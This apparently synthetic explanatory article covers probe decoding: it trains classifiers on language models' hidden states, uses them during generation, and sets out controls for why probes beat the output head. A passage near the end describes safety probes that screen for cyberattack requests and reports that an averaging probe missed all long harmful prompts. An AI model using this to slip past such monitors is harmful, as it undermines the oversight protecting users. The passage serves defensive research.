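# Decoding from a Language Model's Intermediate Layers with a Trained Probe

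## How a language model turns its hidden states into words

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text. An output head converts the last layer's result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone with the model's weights can record its hidden states and train a small classifier, called a probe, to pick out one kind of information from them, such as whether a statement is true. In probe decoding, the probe decides or changes what the model outputs. Researchers study this method because a probe on a middle layer often scores higher than the model's own answers.

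Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report an extreme case. They gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each problem listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. It followed in half the problems. In the other half it didn't, because of a single edit such as negating the conclusion or swapping two of its terms. The model answered YES to every problem, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on layer 18 got 89.8% of the same problems right.

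The two accuracy figures fit either of two explanations. The model may have computed the verdict but failed to output it. Or the probe may have learned to do part of the task itself, using information in the hidden states, since for each test it had trained on 1,160 other problems with the correct answers attached.

The same pattern appears in a larger model. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a logic task with three possible labels (true, false, unknown), each correct for a third of the problems. The model gave "unknown" the highest probability on 999 of 1,000 problems, while a probe reached 83.0% accuracy.

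In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B addition problems with three-digit numbers and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum. They chose the problems so that the model got about half of them wrong, but probes on the deeper layers were right more than 90% of the time. A probe that merely copied the model's answer would have been much less accurate.

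Sun and colleagues also asked whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, the probes could already recover the digits of both input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could find the total until much later in the network. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to find the total at layer 5 too. Sun and colleagues conclude, rightly it seems, that the probes probably sharpen a partial and noisy version of the answer that the model has already computed.

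### One token through the network

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full computation, of which only a short part matters here. When Qwen3-0.6B is about to answer one of the logic problems, its prompt is a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 151,669 (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The model starts by looking up each prompt token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In this model, each row has 1,024 numbers.

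The vectors then pass through 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update for layer ℓ as

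h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value after layer ℓ is the hidden state h_ℓ. Later layers can build on or obscure what earlier layers added.

The next token depends on the hidden state at the last position of the input. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, that position is the only one with access to the whole context. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token:

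logits = W_U norm(h_L)

The standard readout multiplies the normalised hidden state by a matrix with one row per token. This gives each token a logit, a raw score that is large when the hidden state points in the same direction as the token's row and small when it does not. In Qwen3-0.6B, the matrix has 151,669 rows of 1,024 numbers, or about 155 million weights. The smaller Qwen3 models reuse the embedding matrix for the readout, so the same row is used to represent a token as input and to score it as output.

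The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose that YES has a logit of 4, NO has a logit of 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The softmax then gives YES a probability of 88% and NO 12%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is YES. Sampling draws at random from the distribution, so it picks NO about one time in eight. A temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, and greedy decoding still picks YES. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

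When only two answers count, the readout simplifies. Subtract the logit of NO from the logit of YES and the result is the logit margin:

margin = (w_YES − w_NO) · norm(h_L)

Here w_YES and w_NO are the rows of W_U for the two tokens. A positive margin means YES and a negative one means NO. Villuri and colleagues point out that the output head is therefore itself a linear classifier on yes-or-no questions. It measures how far the last hidden state lies along one fixed direction, with a threshold at zero.

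### The linear probe

A linear probe has the same form with different weights, and it can use any layer:

scores = W h + b

Here h is a hidden state, W has one row per possible answer, and b holds one adjustable constant per answer. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. With two answers, a single row is enough, so a two-answer probe on Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 weights and one constant.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that a transformer's architecture makes a linear probe likely to work, even though the network is deep and nonlinear. The unembedding matrix can only pick up information that lies along fixed directions, so training pushes the model to store information that way. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output head with a nonlinear one. The new head reached about 95% accuracy,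 while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some training runs, the linear structure appeared anyway, and the probe also succeeded. This is one toy task, and the argument covers only information that some linear part of the model later uses, which may not include everything in a middle layer.

To train a probe, researchers run the model on problems with known answers and save the hidden state at one layer and one position for each. They then adjust W and b, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). The loss is 0.11 when the correct answer gets 90% and 2.3 when it gets 10%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical procedure, which is to take the last token's hidden state, subtract the average over the data, fit the probe for 1,000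 steps on 70% of the examples and test it on the other 30%.

Small choices in this procedure can greatly affect accuracy. Sun and colleagues tried a probe that predicted the digit as a single number on a line and then rounded it, but it failed at every layer. A probe with a separate row of weights for each of the ten digits reached around 90% accuracy on the same hidden states.

The choice of layer also matters. In the logic problems, the probes of Villuri and colleagues performed near chance through layer 4 and levelled off by layer 16. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models and found that the last layer is often not the best place to probe. For language models, probing at one fixed location 60% of the way up gave on average 86% of the improvement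 available from searching every location. They compared probes only with each other, so their results don't directly show whether a probe beats the model's own output.

The 30% set aside in the recipe is a held-out test set. A probe with a thousand weights can memorise a few hundred examples, so a high score on the training data is little evidence that it works on new ones. A random split often makes the test too easy, because near-copies of training problems can land in the test set. Villuri and colleagues built their problems from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. They trained on 29 structures, tested on the thirtieth, and repeated this until they had tested on every structure. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, since picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the probe's score.

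A probe can score perfectly on held-out examples without detecting what it was trained to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart, and the probes scored 100% in cross-validation. But each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark with its own layout, and the probes had learned to recognize the layout. Cross-validation didn't reveal this because the held-out examples had the same layouts.

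### Scoring a probe against the model

Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, needs to be compared with a baseline. If 90 of 100 answers in a test set are wrong, a rule that labels every answer "wrong" has 90% accuracy without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each class, which gives that rule 50%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.874 for a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers, to show that the probe does not just favour the more common class.

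AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't change with the cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two valid conclusions score 5 and 3, and two invalid ones score 4 and 1, three of the four valid-invalid pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.75. But a cut-off at zero labels all four valid, so accuracy is 50%. The layer-18 probe in the logic study had an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The probe's accuracy is the fair comparison with the model's 50% accuracy, because AUC measures something different.

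Forced choice is one way to obtain the model's answer. It compares the scores of the permitted answers and ignores anything else the model might have written. An answer's score is its log-probability, summed over its tokens if the answer is a short string rather than a single token. In one problem from Yan and colleagues, the correct label was "true", and the scores were −3.49 for "unknown", −5.89 for "true" and −6.18 for "false". Forced choice returns "unknown", which is about 11 times as probable as "true".

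The method depends on comparing the right tokens. A vocabulary may contain several versions of "Yes", such as one with a leading space and one without. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examines a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Comparing a pair of Yes and No tokens that the model never produced gave "yes" on 76% of the questions in the hardest set, where half the correct answers were "yes". Measuring a probe against that baseline would overstate the probe's advantage.

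In free-form answering, the model writes freely and a rule is used to score the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a typical rule for factual questions, which takes the first line, ignores case and punctuation, and counts the reply as correct if that line contains an accepted answer. Phrases such as "not sure" count as abstaining. For one model, 121 of 4,000 replies were invalid, mostly because the model started to reason at length when the test called for a short answer.

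The two methods can give widely different scores. On the logic problems, Qwen3-8B scored 94.3% by forced choice and 84.8% in free-form answering, where 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Whether a probe with 90% accuracy outperforms this model therefore depends on which score the experimenter reports.

### Different training for the same job

The output head and the probe may share a form, but they learn from different things. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, writes out the loss that language models minimise in their main phase of training:

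loss = −Σ_t log P(actual token t | all the tokens before it)

The training target is the next token in the training text, whether or not the text is true. Qwen3's training text contained about 36 trillion tokens, and the same row of W_U has to score YES in every context where the word might appear. Later training on worked tasks and human preferences makes better answers more likely, but the head still has to cover the whole vocabulary.

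A probe's loss is almost the same, except that the target is the correct answer to one task instead of the next token. The probe never has to weigh YES against a comma or the start of an explanation, and training fits its direction and cut-off to about a thousand labelled problems. Because training rewards correct answers, the probe may learn things from the labels that the model had not worked out. With this concern in mind, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, designed a lens, a readout that turns a middle layer's hidden state into scores for the whole vocabulary. They trained it to match the model's own final output, right or wrong, so that training would not reward it for learning anything extra.

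## How a trained probe is used during generation

A probe can affect what a model writes only if it runs during generation and some code acts on its score. The code can be short because the model already computes the hidden states.

### From labelled examples to a running probe

The researcher first saves the frozen model's hidden states on labelled examples, usually with a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes and can read or change that layer's output. If the probe will read the last token of the prompt, one pass over each prompt is enough. If it will read states from the middle of an answer, the researcher has the model generate the answer, then runs the prompt and answer through the model together. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so this single pass recovers the hidden state at every position during generation. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026)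 uses this method to collect states from several points in a model's reasoning, then trains probes on them to predict whether the model will call an external tool.

vLLM, a popular engine for running language models, does not expose hidden states, so *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) recomputes them in a different software library. Small differences between the two implementations can make the recomputed states differ slightly from the originals, which can change the probe's scores. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that reads or edits hidden states inside vLLM.

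Before fitting the probe, most studies standardise the hidden states by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its spread. States produced during generation must be standardised with the same values. If a study saves many states from each text, randomly splitting the states can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions, rather than the states, into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four.

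At generation time, the hook has to read the same layer and the same kind of position as in training. For a one-word answer, the probe runs once, at the last token of the prompt. To guide longer text, it runs at every step. In outline, with layer 18 as the example:

```
# Training: the model's weights stay fixed
for prompt, label in labelled_examples:
    run the model on prompt
    save (hidden state at layer 18, last position) and label
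fit the probe on the saved pairs

# Generation
install a hook that copies layer 18's newest state into h
repeat until the text is complete:
    logits = model(text)               # the hook fills h on the way
    if the probe replaces the output head here:
        token = label with the highest probe score for h
    else if the probe adjusts the candidates:
        keep only the k tokens with the highest logits
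        for each remaining token v:
            logits[v] = logits[v] + beta * score(h, v)
        token = choose from softmax(logits)
    else:
        token = choose from softmax(logits)
    append token to text
```

### What a probe costs to run

Training a probe takes more storage than computation. A hidden state in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. For 100,000 prompts, saving one state per prompt takes 0.8 gigabytes, and saving the embedding and the state after every layer takes 27 gigabytes. If each prompt has 500 tokens, saving one layer's state at every position takes about 410 gigabytes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the states on disk when the probe uses a single layer, because this makes it much faster to try different probes. The saved states also need protection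 because they can encode private information from the prompts, as Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) point out in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*.

Running a linear probe takes very little time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a probe reading the last prompt token at every layer added between 0.35 and 0.69 milliseconds across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The model's own pass over the prompt typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, and each generated token takes another 5 to 50.

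Larger probes slow generation more. Meyoyan and Del Corro found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 26.4 milliseconds to read a prompt and produce one token. Adding a probe that simply pooled the hidden states raised this to 29.7 milliseconds, and a 35-million-parameter probe with its own attention mechanism raised it to 40.3 milliseconds. The usual alternative for screening prompts is to run a separate safety model first. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 this way raised the total time to 123.2 milliseconds and peak memory from 6.5 to 22.8 gigabytes, compared with 7.0 gigabytes for the largest probe.

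A probe that combines information from every token might seem to need all the earlier hidden states in memory. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. Their attention probe gives each token a value v and a relevance score s, and outputs the average value weighted by exp(s). When a new token arrives, the code can update the old average A:

A_new = A_old + β (v_new − A_old)

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight. The code stores only the average and the logarithm of the total weight, so memory use stays constant as the text grows.

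### Four places to use the score

A probe can enter the process at four points:

1. It replaces the output head and picks the answer from a fixed set of labels.
2. Its score changes the logits of the most probable next tokens.
3. It ranks complete answers that the model has already sampled.
4. Its verdict goes back into the residual stream, and the later layers continue from the altered state.

Ranking answers with a probe doesn't change their text, only which one the user sees. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) suggests this could work, since a linear classifier on averaged hidden states could tell correct from incorrect solutions to maths problems about 80% of the time. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) ranks single reasoning steps instead of whole answers, so its probe also influences what the model writes next. The most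 invasive option is to write the probe's verdict back into the model's hidden states. For example, the method in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) makes the smallest change to a hidden state that brings the model's prediction into line with a probe's answer.

The simplest use of a probe is to replace the output head. The code returns the label with the highest probe score, regardless of what the output head would have chosen. The accuracy comparisons in the logic studies use the probe this way. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does the same for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Its probe reads the same position as the output head, but the state it reads may be from an earlier layer. The probe can also be larger than a single linear layer. *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the last position's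 states from all layers.

If the probe's label is the whole answer, the model can skip the layers after the probe. For a probe on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, those are the last ten layers. If the model must then explain the answer, the code appends the label to the text and generation continues as though the model had picked it. In that case the later layers have to run, because the tokens that follow will attend to what those layers computed.

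The system can also use a probe's label to decide what to do next. Meyoyan and Del Corro train probes to label a prompt safe or unsafe, so the system can refuse an unsafe one before the model writes anything. Kramár and colleagues similarly use probes to flag requests that could help with cyberattacks, but pass uncertain cases to a second language model. Sending it about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the second model alone.

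This approach works only when someone knows the question and its possible answers in advance. A YES-or-NO probe will return YES or NO even if the user requests a poem. It cannot abstain unless the researcher adds a label or a confidence threshold for that purpose.

### Adding a score to the candidate tokens

The second use keeps the output head and adjusts its choice. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, give the general rule. For each token v among the k most probable candidates,

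new logit(v) = model's logit(v) + β · score(v)

and every other token gets a probability of zero. The weight β sets how much influence the score has. Suppose two candidates have logits of 5.0 and 4.5, so that the model prefers the first by 62% to 38%. If their scores are 0.2 and 0.9 and β is 1, the new logits are 5.2 and 5.4, and the second candidate leads by 55% to 45%. With β at 0.5, the first stays ahead. Restricting the choice to likely candidates stops a badly wrong score from promoting a nonsensical token, but it also means that the method can't rescue a correct token outside the top k.

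The score added to each logit has to depend on the candidate token as well as on the text so far. An ordinary probe reads the hidden state from before the model has chosen the next token, so it returns the same number for every candidate. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

One way to score k candidate tokens is to append each one to the text and run a scoring model on the result, which takes k extra passes for every token written. The alternative is to combine the current hidden state with each candidate's embedding, which takes one pass for all candidates. Troshin and colleagues compared the two using a separate reward model, rather than a probe on the generating model, and found that the single-pass method performed about as well at avoiding toxic text and controlling sentiment. Guiding generation with a learned score is an older idea than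 probe decoding. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), for instance, trains a scorer to predict from a partial answer how good the finished answer will be.

### A worked case: *Look Before You Leap*

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the less compute-intensive approach to hidden states from the generating model itself. Its method, DESCAPE, is meant to reduce factual errors in free text. The probe estimates how much a candidate's probability depends on a particular group of layers, not whether the candidate is true.

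To find these layers, Ryu and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answers correctly and switched off the feed-forward parts of seven neighbouring layers at a time. They chose the group whose removal did the most damage to the correct answer, which was layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The signal for a candidate v is then

δ(v) = log P(v) − log P_off(v)

where P_off is the probability with those feed-forward parts switched off. A signal of 3 means that the candidate is about 20 times as probable with them on. The signal was near zero for function words and high for names, numbers and other factual content. But made-up content produced extreme values more often than correct content did, and DESCAPE treats such spikes as a warning.

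Measuring δ directly requires a second pass through the model at every step, so Ryu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate it. The probe takes the hidden state from the last layer of the group, concatenated with the candidate's embedding. For Llama, this input has 8,192 numbers, which pass through layers of 256 and 128 units to give a single score. The probe has about 2.1 million parameters. It is trained on measured values of δ for the ten most probable candidates at each step, so it needs no human labels.

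The estimated signal changes a candidate's score as follows:

- Below 0.5, the score stays at log P(v).
- From 0.5 up to 3, the candidate gets a bonus of 0.3.
- Above 3, it loses half of the excess over 3.

One of the test questions asks which country in Northern Europe has had the best scores in the PISA school tests since 2015. The reference answer is Estonia, but Llama normally answers Finland. The rule could reverse this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Finland has a probability of 50% and a signal of 5, while Estonia has 30% and a signal of 2. Finland's score is −0.69 − 1.00 = −1.69, and Estonia's is −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90, so Estonia scores higher. DESCAPE uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers (here five) and extends those with the best total scores, instead of committing to one token at a time.

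The table compares the method with greedy decoding, ordinary beam search and the best of five other methods. The TruthfulQA figure is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. FActScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

| Model | Test | Greedy | Beam search | Best other method | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
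| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 44.4 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FActScore | 47.1 | 44.9 | 50.7 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 41.6 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Mistral-7B | FActScore | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 39.7 | 41.5 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FActScore | 40.7 | 41.4 | 44.0 | 40.8 |

Only the Llama results show a clear advantage. Even for Llama, the TruthfulQA gain over greedy decoding came from more informative answers, whose share rose from 69.9% to 78.2%. The share of truthful answers fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.0%.

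The probe may not be responsible for most of the 20-point gain on FActScore. In a smaller test on 100 examples, Ryu and colleagues set the bonus and penalty to zero so that their version of beam search ran without the probe's influence. It scored 57.8 without the probe and 61.6 with it. The examples may have been easier than the full test, but the probe added only about four points. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, the same comparison gave 43.6 without the probe and 52.8 with it. A second run of the full method scored 48.2, so random variation could account for much of that difference.

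The probe also estimates the signal only roughly. On Llama, it put 56% of candidates in the same range (below 0.5, 0.5 to 3, or above 3) as the measured δ did. Yet DESCAPE scored 48.5 on TruthfulQA with the probe and 46.7 with the measured signal, which suggests that its gains don't depend on estimating δ accurately. The threshold of 3 is also questionable, because factual tokens had an average signal nearly 10 points above that of function words, so the penalty probably falls on many correct tokens. Even so, when the model already ranked the correct token first on short factual questions, that token stayed first at least 97.9% of the time.

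DESCAPE did not consistently improve short answers. With Llama on TriviaQA, it matched the reference answer exactly on 39.8% of questions, against 53.6% for beam search. On Natural Questions, the figure was 1.8%, against 10.1% for greedy decoding, partly because DESCAPE's answers averaged 44 tokens instead of 12. When any reply containing the reference answer counted as correct, DESCAPE scored 75.8%, greedy decoding 75.4% and beam search 77.3%.

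The method takes 27.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 25.0 for greedy decoding and 53.6 for using the measured signal. Much of the speed comes from a rule that stops the search early. In the small test, removing this rule roughly doubled the time per token.

### Why most studies use short answer lists

DESCAPE is unusual in guiding free text. Most studies of probe decoding give the model a short list of possible answers, partly because a probe that covers the whole vocabulary would be enormous. A linear probe needs one row of weights per answer. Qwen3-14B has hidden states of 5,120 numbers and the same 151,669-token vocabulary as Qwen3-0.6B, so a full probe would have

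151,669 × 5,120 ≈ 777 million weights

A YES-or-NO probe on the same model has 5,120 weights and one constant.

For a full-vocabulary probe, finding enough labels is harder than storing the weights. The correct answer to each of Villuri and colleagues' 1,200 logic problems is one of two tokens, so the problems provide no examples of when to choose the other 151,667. Ordinary text provides examples of far more tokens, but a probe trained on it to predict the next token would relearn what the output head already does.

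Reusing the model's token embeddings reduces the number of weights the scorer needs. Troshin and colleagues score a candidate with the product h · W e(v), where h is the hidden state, e(v) is the candidate's embedding and W is a square matrix. At a width of 5,120, W has about 26 million weights. Tokens with similar embeddings get similar scores without separate training. However, having fewer weights limits how many exact pairings the scorer can represent, such as which surnames are acceptable after which first names.

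Free text has a second problem, which a smaller probe doesn't solve. Once the probe changes one token, the model computes all later hidden states from a different text. If the probe replaces "Finland" with "Estonia", every later position can attend to "Estonia". A probe trained on text that the model wrote on its own may then receive hidden states unlike any in its training data, and each further change can take the text further from that data. This risk applies to DESCAPE because its training examples come from ordinary generation.

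How much damage this does is unclear. On questions that require combining several facts, Ryu and colleagues' method kept 84.6% of the answers that ordinary beam search got right. It also corrected enough of beam search's wrong answers to score 35.7% overall, compared with 34.7% for beam search. The test doesn't show whether the lost answers were due to unfamiliar hidden states or to ordinary scoring errors.

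Safety probes can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, although in these cases the unfamiliarity comes from the user's prompt rather than the probe's own earlier outputs. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on short prompts. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 30% of short cyberattack requests and 100% of long ones, probably because the harmful part of a long prompt has little effect on the average. A probe that used the highest score from any ten-token window missed 17% of the short requests and 10% of the long ones. Training on long prompts would also help, but in their work it raised training costs more than tenfold.

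Limiting the probe to a one-word answer from a fixed list avoids both problems. The probe then needs only a few rows of weights, and it doesn't alter the prompt it reads. Researchers can also restrict the output head to the same list and compare the two on identical questions.

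## Why a probe can score higher than the output head, and the control for each reason

A probe and an output head that choose from the same list of answers differ in several ways. The probe has its own cut-off and direction, has been trained on labelled examples of the task, and usually reads an earlier layer, which the experimenter may have picked because it scored well. Any of these differences can raise the probe's accuracy, but only some involve knowledge that the model failed to output. To find the cause of a gain, researchers change one feature of the probe at a time, or compare the probe with a matched baseline that gets the same labels, answer options and test items but not the intermediate layers.

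### A threshold in the wrong place

Under forced choice, a model answers YES whenever its logit margin is above zero. Suppose the margins average +6 on valid conclusions and +4 on invalid ones, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Practically every margin is positive, so the model always answers YES and scores 50% on a balanced test. Yet the margins separate the two groups well. The difference between a random valid case and a random invalid one averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so the valid case has the higher margin with probability

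AUC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 5 puts each group's mean one standard deviation on the correct side, and accuracy rises to Φ(1), or about 84%. A probe with 84% accuracy on this test would beat the model's answers by 34 points without finding anything that the output head had missed.

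The margins in this example have a threshold offset of 5. The control is to fit one number, the cut-off that works best on the probe's training problems, and apply it to the test problems. When Villuri and colleagues did this on their logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 50% to 81.0%, while the probe scored 89.8%. A task with three labels, like the one Yan and colleagues used, needs two fitted numbers, because only the differences between the labels' scores matter.

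Other calibration methods need different information. Platt scaling fits a slope a as well as an offset b, and turns the margin m into a probability:

P(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·m + b)))

The slope in Platt scaling makes the probabilities more realistic. But if the slope is positive, the answer still changes at a single cut-off, m = −b/a, so it makes sense that Platt scaling did no better than the fitted threshold on the logic problems.

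Median-centring subtracts the median margin from every margin, so that half the answers become YES. It needs no labelled problems and also gave 81.0%, but it depends on knowing that half the correct answers are YES. If 80% of the conclusions in the example above were valid, the median would be about 5.7. The centred margins would then give the right answer only 68% of the time, which is worse than always answering YES.

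Content-free calibration replaces the problem with a meaningless placeholder and treats the resulting margin as the offset. On the logic problems it reached only 55.9%, and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations between placeholders.

A threshold fitted to one prompt may not suit another. When Villuri and colleagues reused thresholds on different phrasings, accuracy was 77% to 83% where the phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. A fair baseline therefore needs a threshold fitted to the same prompt the probe uses.

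### A direction that misses the verdict

No threshold can help if the margins put valid and invalid cases in the wrong order. The output head measures the hidden state along one fixed direction, and the verdict may lie along another. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first averages +1 for valid conclusions and −1 for invalid ones, the second is unrelated to validity, and both have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A probe that uses only the first number has an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84% at the best threshold. An output head that uses the sum of the two also picks up the noise in the second, which lowers its AUC to 0.84 and its best accuracy to 76%. If the head uses only the second number, its AUC is 0.5 and no threshold does better than guessing.

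The control is to compare the probe's AUC with the margin's AUC, since neither depends on a cut-off. For a model whose answers carry no information about the verdict, Villuri and colleagues use these two measurements to define three regimes:

- Miscalibrated: the margin's AUC is high, but an offset puts all the margins on one side of the cut-off. One fitted number can repair the answers.
- Misaligned: the probe's AUC is high, but the margin's is near 0.5. A repair needs access to the hidden states.
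- Absent: both AUCs are low, so linear probes have nothing to recover at any layer.

A model can be both miscalibrated and partly misaligned. Qwen3-0.6B seems to be both on the logic problems, because a fitted threshold closes most but not all of the gap between the output head and the probe.

The definitions also don't cover margins that rank the cases backwards. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. Moving the cut-off can't fix this, but reversing every answer would, and that requires no access to hidden states. "Absent" applies only to linear readouts, so a nonlinear probe might still find the verdict, or the model might reach it by reasoning in text first.

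People who talk about hidden knowledge usually mean the misaligned regime. But a high probe AUC and a low margin AUC don't establish that a model is in this regime, because the probe may have learned from its labels to compute a verdict that the model never computed. Most of the remaining controls address this possibility.

### More labels and fewer options

The probe in the logic study was trained on labelled problems, while the model answered without any labelled examples. Three baselines can use the same labels without reading the intermediate layers.

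The smallest control is a logistic regression on the logits of the permitted answers. It learns a weight for each logit and a constant, so it can correct the threshold and little else. A regression on the logits of the whole vocabulary can learn anything that a linear probe on the last layer can, unless the unembedding matrix is degenerate. The output head computes far more logits than the last hidden state has numbers, so any linear function of that state is also a weighted sum of the logits.

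Another control is to retrain only the output head's rows for YES and NO. When the model must choose between YES and NO, this is the same as training a linear probe on the last normalised state. If the retrained head matches the intermediate-layer probe, training on the labels explains the gain, and reading from an earlier layer is unnecessary.

A low-rank fine-tune changes the model itself by adding the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Only the thin matrices are trained. For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. If the fine-tuned model beats the probe, a deployer has good reason to use it. But the result is weak evidence about what the original model computed, because fine-tuning can teach the model to do the task.

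Comparing a probe only with the output head can't separate these effects. For example, the network in *InnerThoughts* reads every layer, is nonlinear and is trained on labels, so it differs from the output head in three ways.

A probe can also score higher because it always returns a permitted label, while a model that writes freely may be marked wrong because of its format. This happened to Qwen3-8B on the logic problems. Of its replies that contained YES or NO, 93.7% were right, which is close to its forced-choice score. Unusable replies therefore explain most of the gap between its free-response and forced-choice scores. The control is to use forced choice for both the model and the probe.

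The probe and the output head also need to choose among equally detailed options. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, point out that the same addition problem can be a different task depending on how numbers are split into tokens. A random guess at the next token is right one time in ten if each digit is a token, but one time in a thousand if each three-digit number is a token. Predicting only the first digit with a probe is therefore easier than predicting the whole number with the output head. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter can add up the head's probabilities for all numbers that start with the same digit.

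### Earlier layers and usable information

Researchers test whether the intermediate layer matters by training the same probe on the last layer, with the same labels and data split. This second probe should read the last layer's state after the final normalisation, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, because the output head reads that version. If the two probes score the same, the gain over the output head doesn't depend on reading an earlier layer. If the intermediate-layer probe scores higher, the answer is easier for the probe to read at that layer.

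An earlier layer can hold more information about the verdict than the last layer, because the model computes the last layer from the earlier ones and processing can lose information but not add it. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Villuri and colleagues apply it to the end of the network, where the last hidden state determines the logit margin and the margin determines the forced-choice answer. The best possible prediction of the verdict can therefore get worse at each step but never better. A linear probe on the last layer can also reproduce the margin exactly, so if it scores well below the calibrated margin on new problems, it probably had too few labels or trained badly.

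The inequality doesn't give the same ordering between two layers at one position. The last-layer state at the final token is a function of the layer-18 states at all positions, not just the one at that token, because attention brings in information from other positions. It may therefore contain details of the premises that the layer-18 state at the final token lacked, and it may have lost details that later layers overwrote.

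The amount of information in a hidden state matters less than how easily a probe can read it. Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that no hidden state can carry more information about a target than the model's input does. For example, the text of a logic problem already determines whether the conclusion follows, so in this sense the prompt contains the answer before the model runs.

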